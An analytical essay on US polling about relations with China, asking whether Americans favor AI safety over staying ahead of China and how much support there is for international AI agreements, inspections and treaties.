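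These changes could have happened without Americans growing fonder of China. Third Way (2026), a center-left think tank, found in its own polling that fewer voters called China an enemy than in 2023, and it attributes the change to pragmatism about dealing with a rival. YouGov's figures are consistent with that explanation. In its May survey, 54 percent called China unfriendly or an enemy, but only 15 percent wanted a more distant relationship, so at least 39 percent of all respondents saw China as unfriendly or an enemy and did not want more distance. It is unclear how many of them wanted a closer relationship. The 35 percent of respondents who did could all come from outside the 54 percent, since the two figures add up to less than 100.

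The parties gave nearly identical answers, with 34 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans favoring a closer relationship. The Chicago Council's surveys, by contrast, regularly find a wide gap between the parties. In July 2026 the Council asked whether the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively limit the growth of its power. Overall, 57 percent chose cooperation and 40 percent chose limits. Among Democrats, 72 percent of liberals and 64 percent of moderates and conservatives chose cooperation. Among Republicans, 63 percent of those who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement chose limits, but 57 percent of the rest chose cooperation.

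Republicans as a whole have also become more supportive of cooperation with China. 央广网's *57%美国民众支持对华友好合作* (2026), a report by Chinese state radio, says their support has risen ten points since 2025, to its highest level since 2019. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in such a finding, but it fits Kafura's breakdown of the party. A ten-point rise from 33 percent in 2025 would put Republican support at about 43 percent in 2026, still more than 20 points below Democratic support.

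YouGov interviewed about 350 Democrats and 290 Republicans, so it could have missed a gap of a few points but was very unlikely to miss one of 20. The difference more likely comes from the alternatives the two questions offered. Many Republicans want to limit China's power, and they had to give that up to choose cooperation in the Council's question but not in YouGov's. The timing of YouGov's poll may also have contributed, since Trump had just come back from talks in Beijing and some Republicans may have been following his lead.

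A survey that the research organization NORC ran with the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, supports the first explanation. According to China Daily, 65 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans wanted Washington to work more closely with China's government on diplomatic issues affecting both countries. Someone could want this and still want to contain China. But the Committee works to improve relations between the two countries, so its survey deserves the same caution as any advocacy group's poll.

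Most Americans choose a mix of cooperating with China and limiting its growth when a poll offers that option. In 2024, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found more support for limits than for cooperation on its usual two-way question. When it also offered the option of doing each when appropriate, 55 percent chose it, including 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans. That 9-point gap was smaller than the one on the two-way question, where Democrats were 19 points more likely than Republicans to choose cooperation. The Council's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 60 percent of Americans and 61 percent of Chinese respondents chose the mixed approach on a similar question. Headlines about the public turning from containment to cooperation, or back again, therefore partly reflect a question that leaves out the option most people prefer.

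### Which kinds of cooperation have majority support

If most people want some of each, the next thing to know is where they would cooperate. In 2025 the Council asked 2,148 adults how important various goals were for relations with China. The percentages who called each one "very important" are in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025):

| Goal | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
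| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding a military conflict | 62 | 71 | 60 | 58 |
| Keeping the American edge in high technology | 58 | 57 | 52 | 68 |
| Reaching a trade agreement | 46 | 54 | 44 | 43 |
| Working with China on issues of common concern | 43 | 66 | 44 | 23 |
| Promoting human rights and democracy in China | 38 | 53 | 35 | 30 |

Majorities in all three groups hold both goals, so supporters of an AI agreement could appeal to the first and opponents to the second. An agreement to keep AI away from nuclear weapons would serve the first goal with little apparent harm to the second. A pause in AI development could bring the two goals into conflict.

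Both parties could support a joint effort on safety despite the 43-point gap between them on common concerns. The table shows priorities, and people often support things they wouldn't call very important. When pollsters ask about particular kinds of cooperation, some have broad support in both parties.

**Arms control** is the closest match to an AI agreement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that 79 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans favored negotiating arms control agreements, probably citing the Council's 2020 survey. In the same poll, 87 percent of each party favored sanctions on Chinese officials over human rights, so most people in each party supported both policies. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that majorities across party lines also supported arms control talks in the 2019 survey.

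The 2020 result is more striking because support for arms control evidently held up in a bad year for China's reputation. Smeltz and Kafura's *Do Republicans and Democrats Want a Cold War with China?* reports that a majority of Americans that year called China's rise a critical threat, for the first time in nearly two decades, and that the public was split between containment and cooperation. But the result is old, and the Council's more recent reports combine arms control with climate change when they discuss shared challenges.

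In 2020, 72 percent of Americans also favored working with China on **climate change**, according to a Council figure cited by CSIS, a Washington think tank. But people may want to cooperate without expecting much to come of it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Critical of China's Global Role*, most respondents thought the two countries had little ability to cooperate on climate policy or on fighting infectious disease.

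**Health** divides people more. In YouGov's May survey, 39 percent said American companies should share medical research with Chinese companies, 31 percent said they should not and 30 percent were not sure. Only 14 percent of the American "thought leaders" CSIS surveyed called global health the most promising area for cooperation, compared with 37 percent for climate change.

On **technology**, more Americans oppose cooperation with China than support it. When YouGov asked the same question about AI research, 10 percent favored sharing it, 53 percent were opposed and 36 percent were not sure. Only the kind of research differed between the two questions, so the 29-point drop in support must come from how people see AI, or at least from what they think it is worth to a competitor.

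The Council's results agree. In its March 2026 poll for NPR, 69 percent favored banning American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, including 87 percent of Republicans, 65 percent of independents and 61 percent of Democrats. Democratic support had fallen from 78 percent in 2024 to 56 percent in 2025. Still, a majority of Democrats backed the ban in all three years, even as their support for cooperation in general rose sharply.

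These answers concern companies handing over products and research, so we can't infer from them how people would feel about officials comparing ways to test a dangerous model, which is roughly what Bessent described before the Shenzhen meeting. A respondent could oppose handing over research because it helps a competitor, yet support comparing tests because it makes an accident less likely. But an opponent of shared guardrails could easily describe them as giving American AI research to China, which most people with an opinion on it oppose.

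### What the questions leave out

Only some of these questions mention a downside. When the Council asks about large cuts in trade with China, it adds that they could mean higher costs for American consumers. Support was 34 percent in 2026, but 57 percent agreed in 2021 after the same warning, so people will sometimes accept higher costs to keep China at a distance. The option of "friendly cooperation and engagement" doesn't mention anything the United States might give up for it, such as some of its lead in AI or the freedom to develop a particular weapon. The 57 percent who chose it in July may therefore include many who would stop supporting it if they heard what it might require.

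None of these questions covers enforcement either, such as what should happen if China broke its word, or whether Chinese inspectors could visit American sites in return for access to Chinese ones. This omission matters a great deal for an AI limit that neither side can easily check. It may not matter much for a trade deal, because both governments can count soybean shipments and either can restore its tariffs. Even the arms control question covered only negotiating, and plenty of people would approve of talks but reject the resulting agreement.

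The tariff question comes closest to describing an actual agreement because it specifies what each country would do. It also resembles the truce of November 2025, under which the United States lowered tariffs and China agreed to buy more soybeans, so the 72 percent were asked to approve something close to current policy. An equally specific question about AI might describe an agreement in which both countries test their most advanced models before release and tell each other about serious failures. If the agreement also offered China advanced chips in return, as in the "chips for safety" idea that Singer opposes, it would conflict with the views of the 69 percent who don't want to sell China sensitive technology.

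## Polls that set AI safety against staying ahead of China

President Trump has resisted calls to slow down AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Swartz notes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) that Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House "AI czar" David Sacks have argued against strict regulation on similar grounds. Pollsters have tested this argument by asking people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. In some polls about four in five people choose safety, while in others opinion is almost evenly divided. Most of the difference seems to come from how the questions describe what the United States would lose.

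### How much Americans want to lead

Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 members of its American Trends Panel how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent called it extremely or very important. In Pew's full results, another 34 percent called it somewhat important and 22 percent called it not too or not at all important.

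RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) seems to describe a public much keener on American leadership in AI. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government, asked 2,000 people in spring 2025 to rate the importance of that leadership from 0 to 10. Seventy-two percent gave it a 6 or higher. RAND's analysts called this "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win.

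But a 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale. Forty-four percent gave a 9 or 10, almost the same as Pew's share for "extremely" or "very" important. Adding those who answered "somewhat" raises Pew's figure to 77 percent. The two surveys probably found much the same opinion but used different cutoffs to report it.

Republicans and older people care most about the US leading in AI. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The age gap was wider, with 56 percent of people 65 and older saying so compared with 26 percent of those under 30. These groups also have the lowest opinion of China, and that may be why they want the US to lead, though the overlap alone doesn't show this.

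RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after controlling for sex, education and age. But familiarity made little difference to how worried people were about China leading. RAND infers that this worry comes from how people see competition with China in general, not from what they know about AI. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it only shows that worry has little link to familiarity with AI. A better test would compare people who like China with people who don't.

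Ratings like these also can't show how much leading matters to people compared with other goals. AP-NORC came closer in a poll that asked 2,140 adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. The poll ran on September 24–28, 2026, overlapping with Xi's visit to Washington. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same about competing with countries like China. Competition came last of the six goals that the Associated Press described, behind protecting workers, limiting environmental harm, economic growth and innovation. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control but disagreed sharply about competition.

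An earlier poll for the Human Artistry Campaign also found that guardrails on AI were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The campaign speaks for actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so this is an advocacy poll, though its result agrees with AP-NORC's.

AP-NORC let respondents rate every goal as very important, so the low rating for competition shows that many people don't see it as a priority. It doesn't show what those who do would choose if they had to pick between goals. Among Republicans, 54 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, and the same share told Pew that it was highly important to lead, so arguments for restraint and for speed each start with support from about half the party.

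### Who Americans think is ahead

The phrase "staying ahead" of China implies that the United States is ahead, but only 12 percent of Americans in Pew's June survey said it was more advanced in developing AI. Another 36 percent said China was, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Many of these respondents were probably mistaken, since American companies make the strongest publicly available models.

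Gallup found similar doubts in 2025, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that wants to strengthen America's technological position against its rivals. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 22 percent of adults thought the United States was falling behind other countries, 12 percent thought it was moving ahead, 34 percent thought it was keeping pace and 32 percent were unsure. The question was about whether the country was gaining or losing ground, and it covered all other countries, so the results can't be combined with Pew's to show a trend.

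In Pew's survey, the groups more likely to think China is ahead care less about American leadership. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead, by 43 percent to 30, and less likely to call American leadership very important. The same pattern holds for women compared with men, with 41 percent of women and 31 percent of men thinking China is ahead. Perhaps people who are proud of American power tend both to want the lead and to assume the country has it. Comparisons between groups don't show whether this is right, because the Democrats who think China is ahead may not be the same Democrats who care little about leading.

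Polls that make people choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China are harder to interpret when some respondents think China already leads. Those respondents might take "letting China take the lead" to mean no loss, or to mean giving up the chance to catch up. They could also support an agreement by both countries to stop developing more powerful systems because it would stop the leader, or oppose it because it would keep the United States in second place.

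Few Americans expect AI to improve relations between the United States and China. Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens what effect AI would have on several areas of life over the next ten years. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 5 percent expected a positive effect on U.S.-China relations, 43 percent a negative one and 22 percent an equal mix, while 30 percent were not sure. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) notes that this was the lowest positive share for any of the seven areas. Forty-eight percent of Democrats expected a negative effect, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

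That pessimism could lead someone to favor talks to prevent the damage, or to think talks are hopeless. Annenberg also finished interviewing two months before Trump's trip to Beijing and six months before the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue, so the answers don't reflect either event.

### The forced choices

Gallup's 2025 survey with SCSP has the most lopsided result. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to keep its rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Majorities in every political group chose the rules, including 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats.

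In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If Gallup asked everyone both questions, at least 80 + 79 − 100 = 59 percent wanted the country to be ahead and also wanted to keep safety rules that might slow AI development. Most of them may see no contradiction. In the question about rules, Gallup told respondents that development could become slower, but not that another country would then overtake the United States.

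In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to AI development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). One Democratic and one Republican firm conducted the poll for the network.

In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI regulation, presenting it as potentially giving up the lead to China. Swartz, who works for the company, reports that a majority still chose stricter rules. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, although they were more opposed than Democrats or independents. In the company's survey a year earlier, majorities of every party supported stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep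 America's lead and slow down China's AI development.

Two other polls found the public much more divided. In a *Politico* poll from September 2026, 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes *Politico*'s finding that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

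*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes the other, older poll, a survey of American adults by the research company Public First, published in May 2024. It is the only poll here in which more people chose speed. Forty-three percent wanted to stay at the frontier of the technology, 35 percent wanted responsible development even if China took the lead, and 22 percent didn't know.

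About a month later, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution in AI development, got a very different result. Its poll of 1,040 Americans, which TIME published, found that 75 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible.

The table gives the main wording of each choice, or the pollster's summary of it. The questions are in order of how much loss they mention, from least to most.

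| Poll | Choice for care | Choice for speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vigers and Lall, adults, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | Develop "as quickly as possible", even with fewer rules | 80% care, 9% speed |
| TIME, voters, June 2024 | "Taking a careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move fast "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" | 75% care in each party |
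| Balara, registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully "to manage potential risks to the U.S." | Advance rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% care, 20% speed |
| Swartz, registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if this potentially gives China the lead | No stricter rules | Majority for care |
| Goddard, *Politico* poll, September 2026 | Acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk from AI | Not acceptable | Split |
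| Dupont and colleagues, adults, May 2024 | Develop responsibly, even if it means "letting other countries like China take the lead" | Develop rapidly, to have "the world's most powerful systems" | 35% care, 43% speed |

### Why the results differ

The two 2024 polls are the most useful pair to compare because both were national and they were taken only weeks apart. Opinion can't have changed much in that time, yet 75 percent supported a careful approach in one poll and 35 percent did in the other.

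The AI Policy Institute's question presented caution as a way to keep dangerous tools away from foreign adversaries, which gave respondents who worried about China a reason to choose it. The question also left out which country would be first if the United States wasn't. In Public First's cautious option, China would take the lead. Each question somewhat favors one side, and averaging the results probably wouldn't give the true level of support for caution, because respondents were considering two different proposals.

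The "don't know" answers explain only a little of the gap. If we leave out the 22 percent who gave that answer in Public First's poll, support for care rises from 35 to 45 percent. Leaving out the "don't know" answers in Gallup's poll raises its figure from 80 to 90 percent.

In another early poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project founded by the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or allow it. Sixty-six percent chose limits and 19 percent chose rapid development. After the same respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 percent chose limits and 33 percent chose rapid development, so the lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17.

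The group had an interest in showing that the argument works, and people who answer the same question twice may guess that the pollster expects them to change their minds. But half the sample still wanted limits. Experiments that randomly assign people to different wordings can measure such effects more reliably.

Mentioning China may also change who chooses caution, even when the overall share stays the same. In May 2026 Fox News asked voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, without naming a rival. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 80 percent chose protection and 19 percent innovation, almost the same split as in the December poll that mentioned China.

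But the age pattern was reversed. In May, 88 percent of voters 65 and older put protection first, compared with 66 percent of those under 30. In December, voters under 30 had been more likely than the oldest group to favor going slowly. The reversal would make sense if older people want strong safeguards but also care more about beating China. However, the two questions differed in other ways too, and "innovation" may simply appeal to the young. Polls also disagree on which age group is more worried about AI itself. In one survey this year, older voters were much more concerned, while AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of development.

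The certainty of the loss should also matter, since a reasonable person might accept some risk of falling behind but refuse to fall behind for sure. The polls provide little evidence on this, because Change Research and *Politico* both described the loss as only potential. They still got different results. One difference is that Change Research asked about stricter rules and *Politico* asked about slowing down. Many people may doubt that stricter rules would cause the loss, because they believe companies can follow them without slowing down much.

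The answers in *Politico*'s poll may be rational, even though human extinction would be worse than losing a technological race. "A real possibility" can mean one chance in three or one in a thousand. Some respondents may also think that a Chinese system would be more likely to cause extinction, and so see an American lead as safer.

The danger people have in mind could affect their choice in the same way. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. People who fear that a hostile government will misuse AI have a reason to want the United States ahead of it, while those who fear that AI will escape anyone's control have less reason to care which country it belongs to.

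Most of these polls also offer no middle option. When Quinnipiac offered four choices about what American AI companies should do, 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a poll that offered only a halt or a race, people who wanted to slow down would have had to choose one or the other.

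The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June 2026 and asked about banning data centers in their area. The ban was chosen by 57 percent when the alternative was data centers with no special rules for AI, but an identically described ban was chosen by 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with safety requirements and other guardrails.

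The institute also asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. Sixty-three percent preferred a ban to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred it to mandatory safety standards. Either result alone could give a misleading picture of how many voters want to stop advanced AI. The institute interprets support for the ban as mostly a rejection of having no rules, which seems right.

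By the same reasoning, the 80 percent who chose care over speed may include many people who would have chosen rapid development with good safeguards if the pollster had offered it. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. This is strong evidence that people want standards but weaker evidence that they would accept a long delay, since respondents could have imagined a short one.

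Differences in who took part probably explain the least of the gap between the polls. Voters in the Fox News poll heavily favored care, while adults in Public First's poll leaned toward speed. Age should have slightly the opposite effect, because registered voters are older on average than all adults, and older people care more about leading. Differences in party makeup are also too small to explain the gap. Republicans are 20 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that leading is very important, so a sample with five more Republicans and five fewer Democrats per hundred people would show only about one more point of support for leading.

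Timing may have contributed a little. In Fox's December 2025 poll, 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, so Public First might find more support for caution if it repeated its question now. But *Politico* still found a split in September 2026, so a question that makes the possible loss clear can divide the public.

### Why these polls don't test an agreement

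In all these questions, the United States either races China or holds back alone, so none of them measures support for an agreement that would bind both countries.

Public First's poll counted everyone who chose speed together, but their written comments suggest that some would be more open to an agreement with China than others. A Republican man in his late fifties or early sixties wanted to keep racing because "Other countries will have no limits". He was objecting to limits that applied only to Americans, so an agreement might satisfy him if he thought China would keep it. Another man who chose speed wanted the United States to be the number one leader in AI to keep the world safe, and he would probably dislike any limit that allowed China to catch up.

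We can make the difference more exact by imagining that a person gives each outcome a score. Let A be the score if both countries hold back, B the score if both race, and C the score if the United States holds back alone. The forced choices roughly compare C with B. An agreement offers A, but with some probability p that China cheats and leaves the United States with C. The person should prefer the agreement to a race when

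(1 − p) × A + p × C > B

If A is higher than C, this is the same as

p < (A − B) / (A − C)

Suppose a person gives 10 to both countries holding back, 6 to a race and 0 to holding back alone. This person chooses speed in a forced choice, because 6 is more than 0. But the limit on p is (10 − 6) / (10 − 0), or 0.4, so they should also support an agreement if the chance of Chinese cheating seems lower than 40 percent. Inspections that cut that chance from 50 to 20 percent would lead this person to support the agreement but would not change their answer to the forced choice.

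Someone who would want the United States to hold back even if China pulled ahead prefers that outcome to a race. If this person likes it even better when both countries hold back, the agreement is worth supporting however likely China is to cheat, because they prefer both possible outcomes to a race. On this reasoning, the share of people who accept losing the lead would be a minimum for the share who should support a similar limit on both countries.

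It would be risky to treat these polls as evidence of support for an agreement with Beijing. Someone who wants stricter rules at home may not want to bargain with China for them, especially if it wanted American chips or Chinese inspectors in American data centers in return. The United States could also drop a domestic rule more easily than a treaty if China started to pull ahead. The drop from 66 to 50 percent suggests that some people who choose limits change their answer once they have thought about who else is building AI.

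## Polls that ask about AI agreements

Only a few American polls have asked directly about an international agreement on AI. Majorities supported each proposal, but none of the proposals was for an agreement with China. Only one question was clearly about an AI agreement that included China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked whether people would trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply, and 74 percent said they would not. The claim that most Americans want an AI deal with Beijing is therefore an inference from questions about other countries in general.

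### What the polls asked

Most of the evidence on support comes from the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, which briefs people on a policy before asking them to decide on it. Its *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports support for an international agency to inspect large AI projects and a treaty banning AI weapons. The group asked about the treaty again a year later, in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The most recent question is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of the institute's June poll.

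| Poll | What people judged | Where China comes in | Type of agreement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2024, 3,610 registered voters | An international agency to set standards for large-scale AI and inspect whether developers meet them | Not named in the proposal | Shared guardrails, with inspection | 77% favor (R 71, D 84) |
| Program for Public Consultation, same survey | A treaty banning autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it | Not named in the proposal | Ban on one use, with enforcement | 81% favor (R 77, D 85) |
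| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025, 1,202 adults | The same treaty | Not named in the proposal | Ban on one use, with enforcement | 74% favor (R 75, D 77) |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Working "with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI" | In the argument against | Shared guardrails | 55% support, 26% oppose (R 49, D 55 support) |
| America's New Majority Project, July 2024 or earlier | Whether to trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI development | Named as a party | Limit, with no mention of inspection | 74% do not trust it (R 82, D 66) |

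Nobody seems to have polled Americans on a contact channel, although it is the only type of agreement that both governments have confirmed. It is probably the easiest type to support, since most Americans already favor working with China on some issues, but no poll has tested whether that support extends to AI. The only question about a more demanding agreement, limiting AI development together with China, measured trust, so we don't know how many people would support such a limit.

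Other pollsters have asked many questions about AI without publishing any results on agreements. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) published the answers to 30 questions from a survey of 1,099 adult citizens. The questions covered whether AI will ever write good stand-up comedy and whether conscious machines should have legal rights, but not whether the United States should make agreements with other countries. YouGov did not report the answers to another 55 questions from the survey, so it may have asked about agreements without publishing the results.

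In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether the United States should establish AI guardrails, and 91 percent said this was important. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) also focuses on domestic regulation and on how people weigh AI's dangers against its benefits. The December 2026 survey by Kafura and colleagues did ask about cooperating with Beijing on shared challenges, but the examples in its published findings are climate change and arms control.

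Naming China in these questions could raise or lower support. Support might fall, as it does when a poll asks about sharing AI research with Chinese companies, which only a tenth of Americans favor. It might also rise, because an agreement with France and Japan would restrain American companies but not America's main competitor, while one that included China would restrain both. Without a poll that asks the question with and without naming China, support for "international" standards can't reliably be used to estimate support for a deal with Beijing.

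### The Maryland surveys

The Maryland polls are public consultation surveys, in which respondents rate how convincing they find the arguments on both sides before they decide. Experts from each side review the material to check that the briefing is balanced and the arguments are the strongest available.

The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in English and Spanish between July 30 and August 7, 2025. The respondents came from several opt-in panels. The response rate was 7.9 percent, and the stated margin of error is three points. Most questions concerned rules inside the United States, but one asked about a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control.

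The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes a treaty that would ban developing and using these weapons, with a United Nations agency to monitor and enforce the ban. Seventy-four percent of respondents wanted the United States to work toward such a treaty, including 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats. Support differed little between the quarter of respondents in the most Republican states (71 percent) and the quarter in the most Democratic states (76 percent).

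Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents also found the arguments against the treaty convincing. One was that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Another was that if the United States and its allies restrained themselves, enemies that used the weapons could gain the upper hand. More respondents, between 74 and 81 percent, found the supporting arguments convincing. These included the danger that such weapons could get out of control and the difficulty of knowing the risks before anyone deploys them.

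The warning about enemies is the argument that an opponent of an agreement with China would be most likely to use. At least 60 percent found it convincing and 74 percent favored the treaty, so if everyone answered both questions, the share who did both must be at least

60 + 74 − 100 = 34 percent

So at least a third of adults wanted the treaty even though they accepted that an enemy might take advantage of it. Perhaps they trusted the UN agency to catch violations, or thought the danger from the weapons was worse. They may also have used "convincing" loosely. When majorities give that rating to every argument on both sides, some people are probably giving it to anything that sounds reasonable.

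Support for the treaty fell from 81 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2025, a drop of seven points in about 18 months. But the 2024 survey covered registered voters, the 2025 survey covered all adults, and the two used different panel suppliers. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because support for each of the five domestic proposals in both surveys changed by no more than four points, and rose for two of them.

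Most of the drop was among Democrats, whose support for the treaty fell from 85 to 77 percent, while Republican support went from 77 to 75. Democrats also became less supportive of requiring AI programs to pass a government test before companies or agencies use them for important decisions about people's lives. Their support for that proposal fell from 88 to 81 percent, while Republican support rose from 76 to 84. Trump replaced Biden between the two surveys, and people may be more willing to give the government a new responsibility when their own party runs it. This explanation fits the testing proposal better than the treaty, since Republican support for the treaty didn't rise under Trump.

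The treaty goes much further than anything Washington and Beijing have discussed in public. The 2024 statement in Lima covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and set up no inspections. The November 2026 understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it, would keep humans involved in decisions, which is less than a ban on developing a whole class of weapons. Someone who supports the treaty would probably support these smaller commitments too, unless they think promises without enforcement are worthless.

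The smaller commitments also fit what Americans say about the use of force. When YouGov asked whom people trusted more to make decisions about deadly force, 53 percent chose the leaders of the American military, 3 percent chose the military's AI systems, 16 percent trusted both equally, and 28 percent weren't sure. The question didn't mention other countries, and someone could want humans to make these decisions in the American military without wanting a treaty about it.

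China's part in the proposed treaty is unclear. The Program for Public Consultation lists Russia, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Israel, but not China, among the major military powers that, like the United States, have not backed a ban. Respondents who imagined an enemy ignoring the treaty may have been thinking of China, Russia or a terrorist group. The survey doesn't show how many would have answered differently if the treaty had been with Beijing alone.

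### An agency with inspectors

The 2024 survey's other international question comes closer to the agreements that AI specialists have in mind. It described an agency for large-scale AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. The AI agency would write international standards and have the authority to monitor and inspect for compliance. OpenAI and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had both proposed something like it.

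The Program for Public Consultation found that 77 percent of the 3,610 registered voters favored the idea. Support was 84 percent among Democrats and 71 percent among Republicans, a wider gap than on autonomous weapons. Many voters also worried about the agency, and a majority found it convincing that international agencies may abuse their power.

This is the best evidence that Americans would accept verification, but it doesn't show that they would accept a verified limit on how powerful AI systems can be. An agency can inspect whether developers follow safety standards while letting them build systems as powerful as they like. Under a limit or pause, inspectors would need to confirm that nobody was building systems above the permitted level. American companies would also lose the ability to build those systems, which is much more valuable than the time it takes to run a test.

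Inspections would also apply to both sides. People who like the idea of inspectors in Chinese data centers may feel differently about foreign inspectors in Virginia, where many American data centers are. Respondents could infer from the comparison with the IAEA that both sides would be inspected, but many people know the agency only from news about Iran, a country whose nuclear program Americans want inspected. A poll on a verified agreement should say explicitly that both countries would be inspected.

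The result is also almost three years old. The program's 2025 release covers five domestic proposals and the weapons treaty, but not the inspection agency. Since early 2024, AI has become far more capable and Americans have grown more worried about it, which might raise support. The presidency has also passed from someone who favored working through international bodies to someone who told the November gathering in Shenzhen that he opposed worldwide regulation of AI, which might lower support among his voters.

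### Shared standards with China on the outside

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about shared safety standards for advanced AI, which the question compared to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. Fifty-five percent supported the United States working with other countries on such standards, 26 percent opposed it and 19 percent weren't sure. The margin of error was 4.2 points, so the low end of the range for support is just above half.

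The institute gave respondents an argument for each side before they answered. The argument for an agreement was that the risks cross borders and that "coordinating with allies" would make standards work better. The argument against was that it could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Both arguments put China outside the agreement. A voter who read the question carefully would have concluded that the other countries were friendly, and the institute labeled the proposal "Coordinate with allies on standards" in its report on the poll.

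The only agreement question that mentions China is about an agreement without it. In the same poll, 64 percent of voters supported export controls on AI technology going to rivals such as China and Russia, including 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats. An agreement with allies would be easy to combine with those controls. An agreement with Beijing could also be compatible with them if it didn't involve sharing technology, but voters weren't asked whether they would accept that combination.

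Independents supported shared standards most, with 60 percent in favor and 16 percent opposed. Democrats supported them by 55 to 28 percent and Republicans by 49 to 33. Because the poll included only about 340 Republicans and a similar number of Democrats, the six-point gap between the parties could be due to chance. The margin of error for Republicans is more than five points, so it is also unclear whether a majority of the party's voters are in favor.

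Shared standards had less support than the domestic measures in the poll. When the institute asked about mandatory safety testing before release, also with an argument on each side, 71 percent were in favor and 13 percent were opposed. Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies had 69 percent support, and cybersecurity requirements for developers had 70 percent. The same people answered all these questions for the same sponsor on the same days, so neither the sample nor the sponsor can explain the difference. Voters seem less sure about AI rules that involve other countries. The arguments may explain some of the difference, because the one against shared standards mentioned the threat from China, while the one against whistleblower protections was about lawsuits and leaks.

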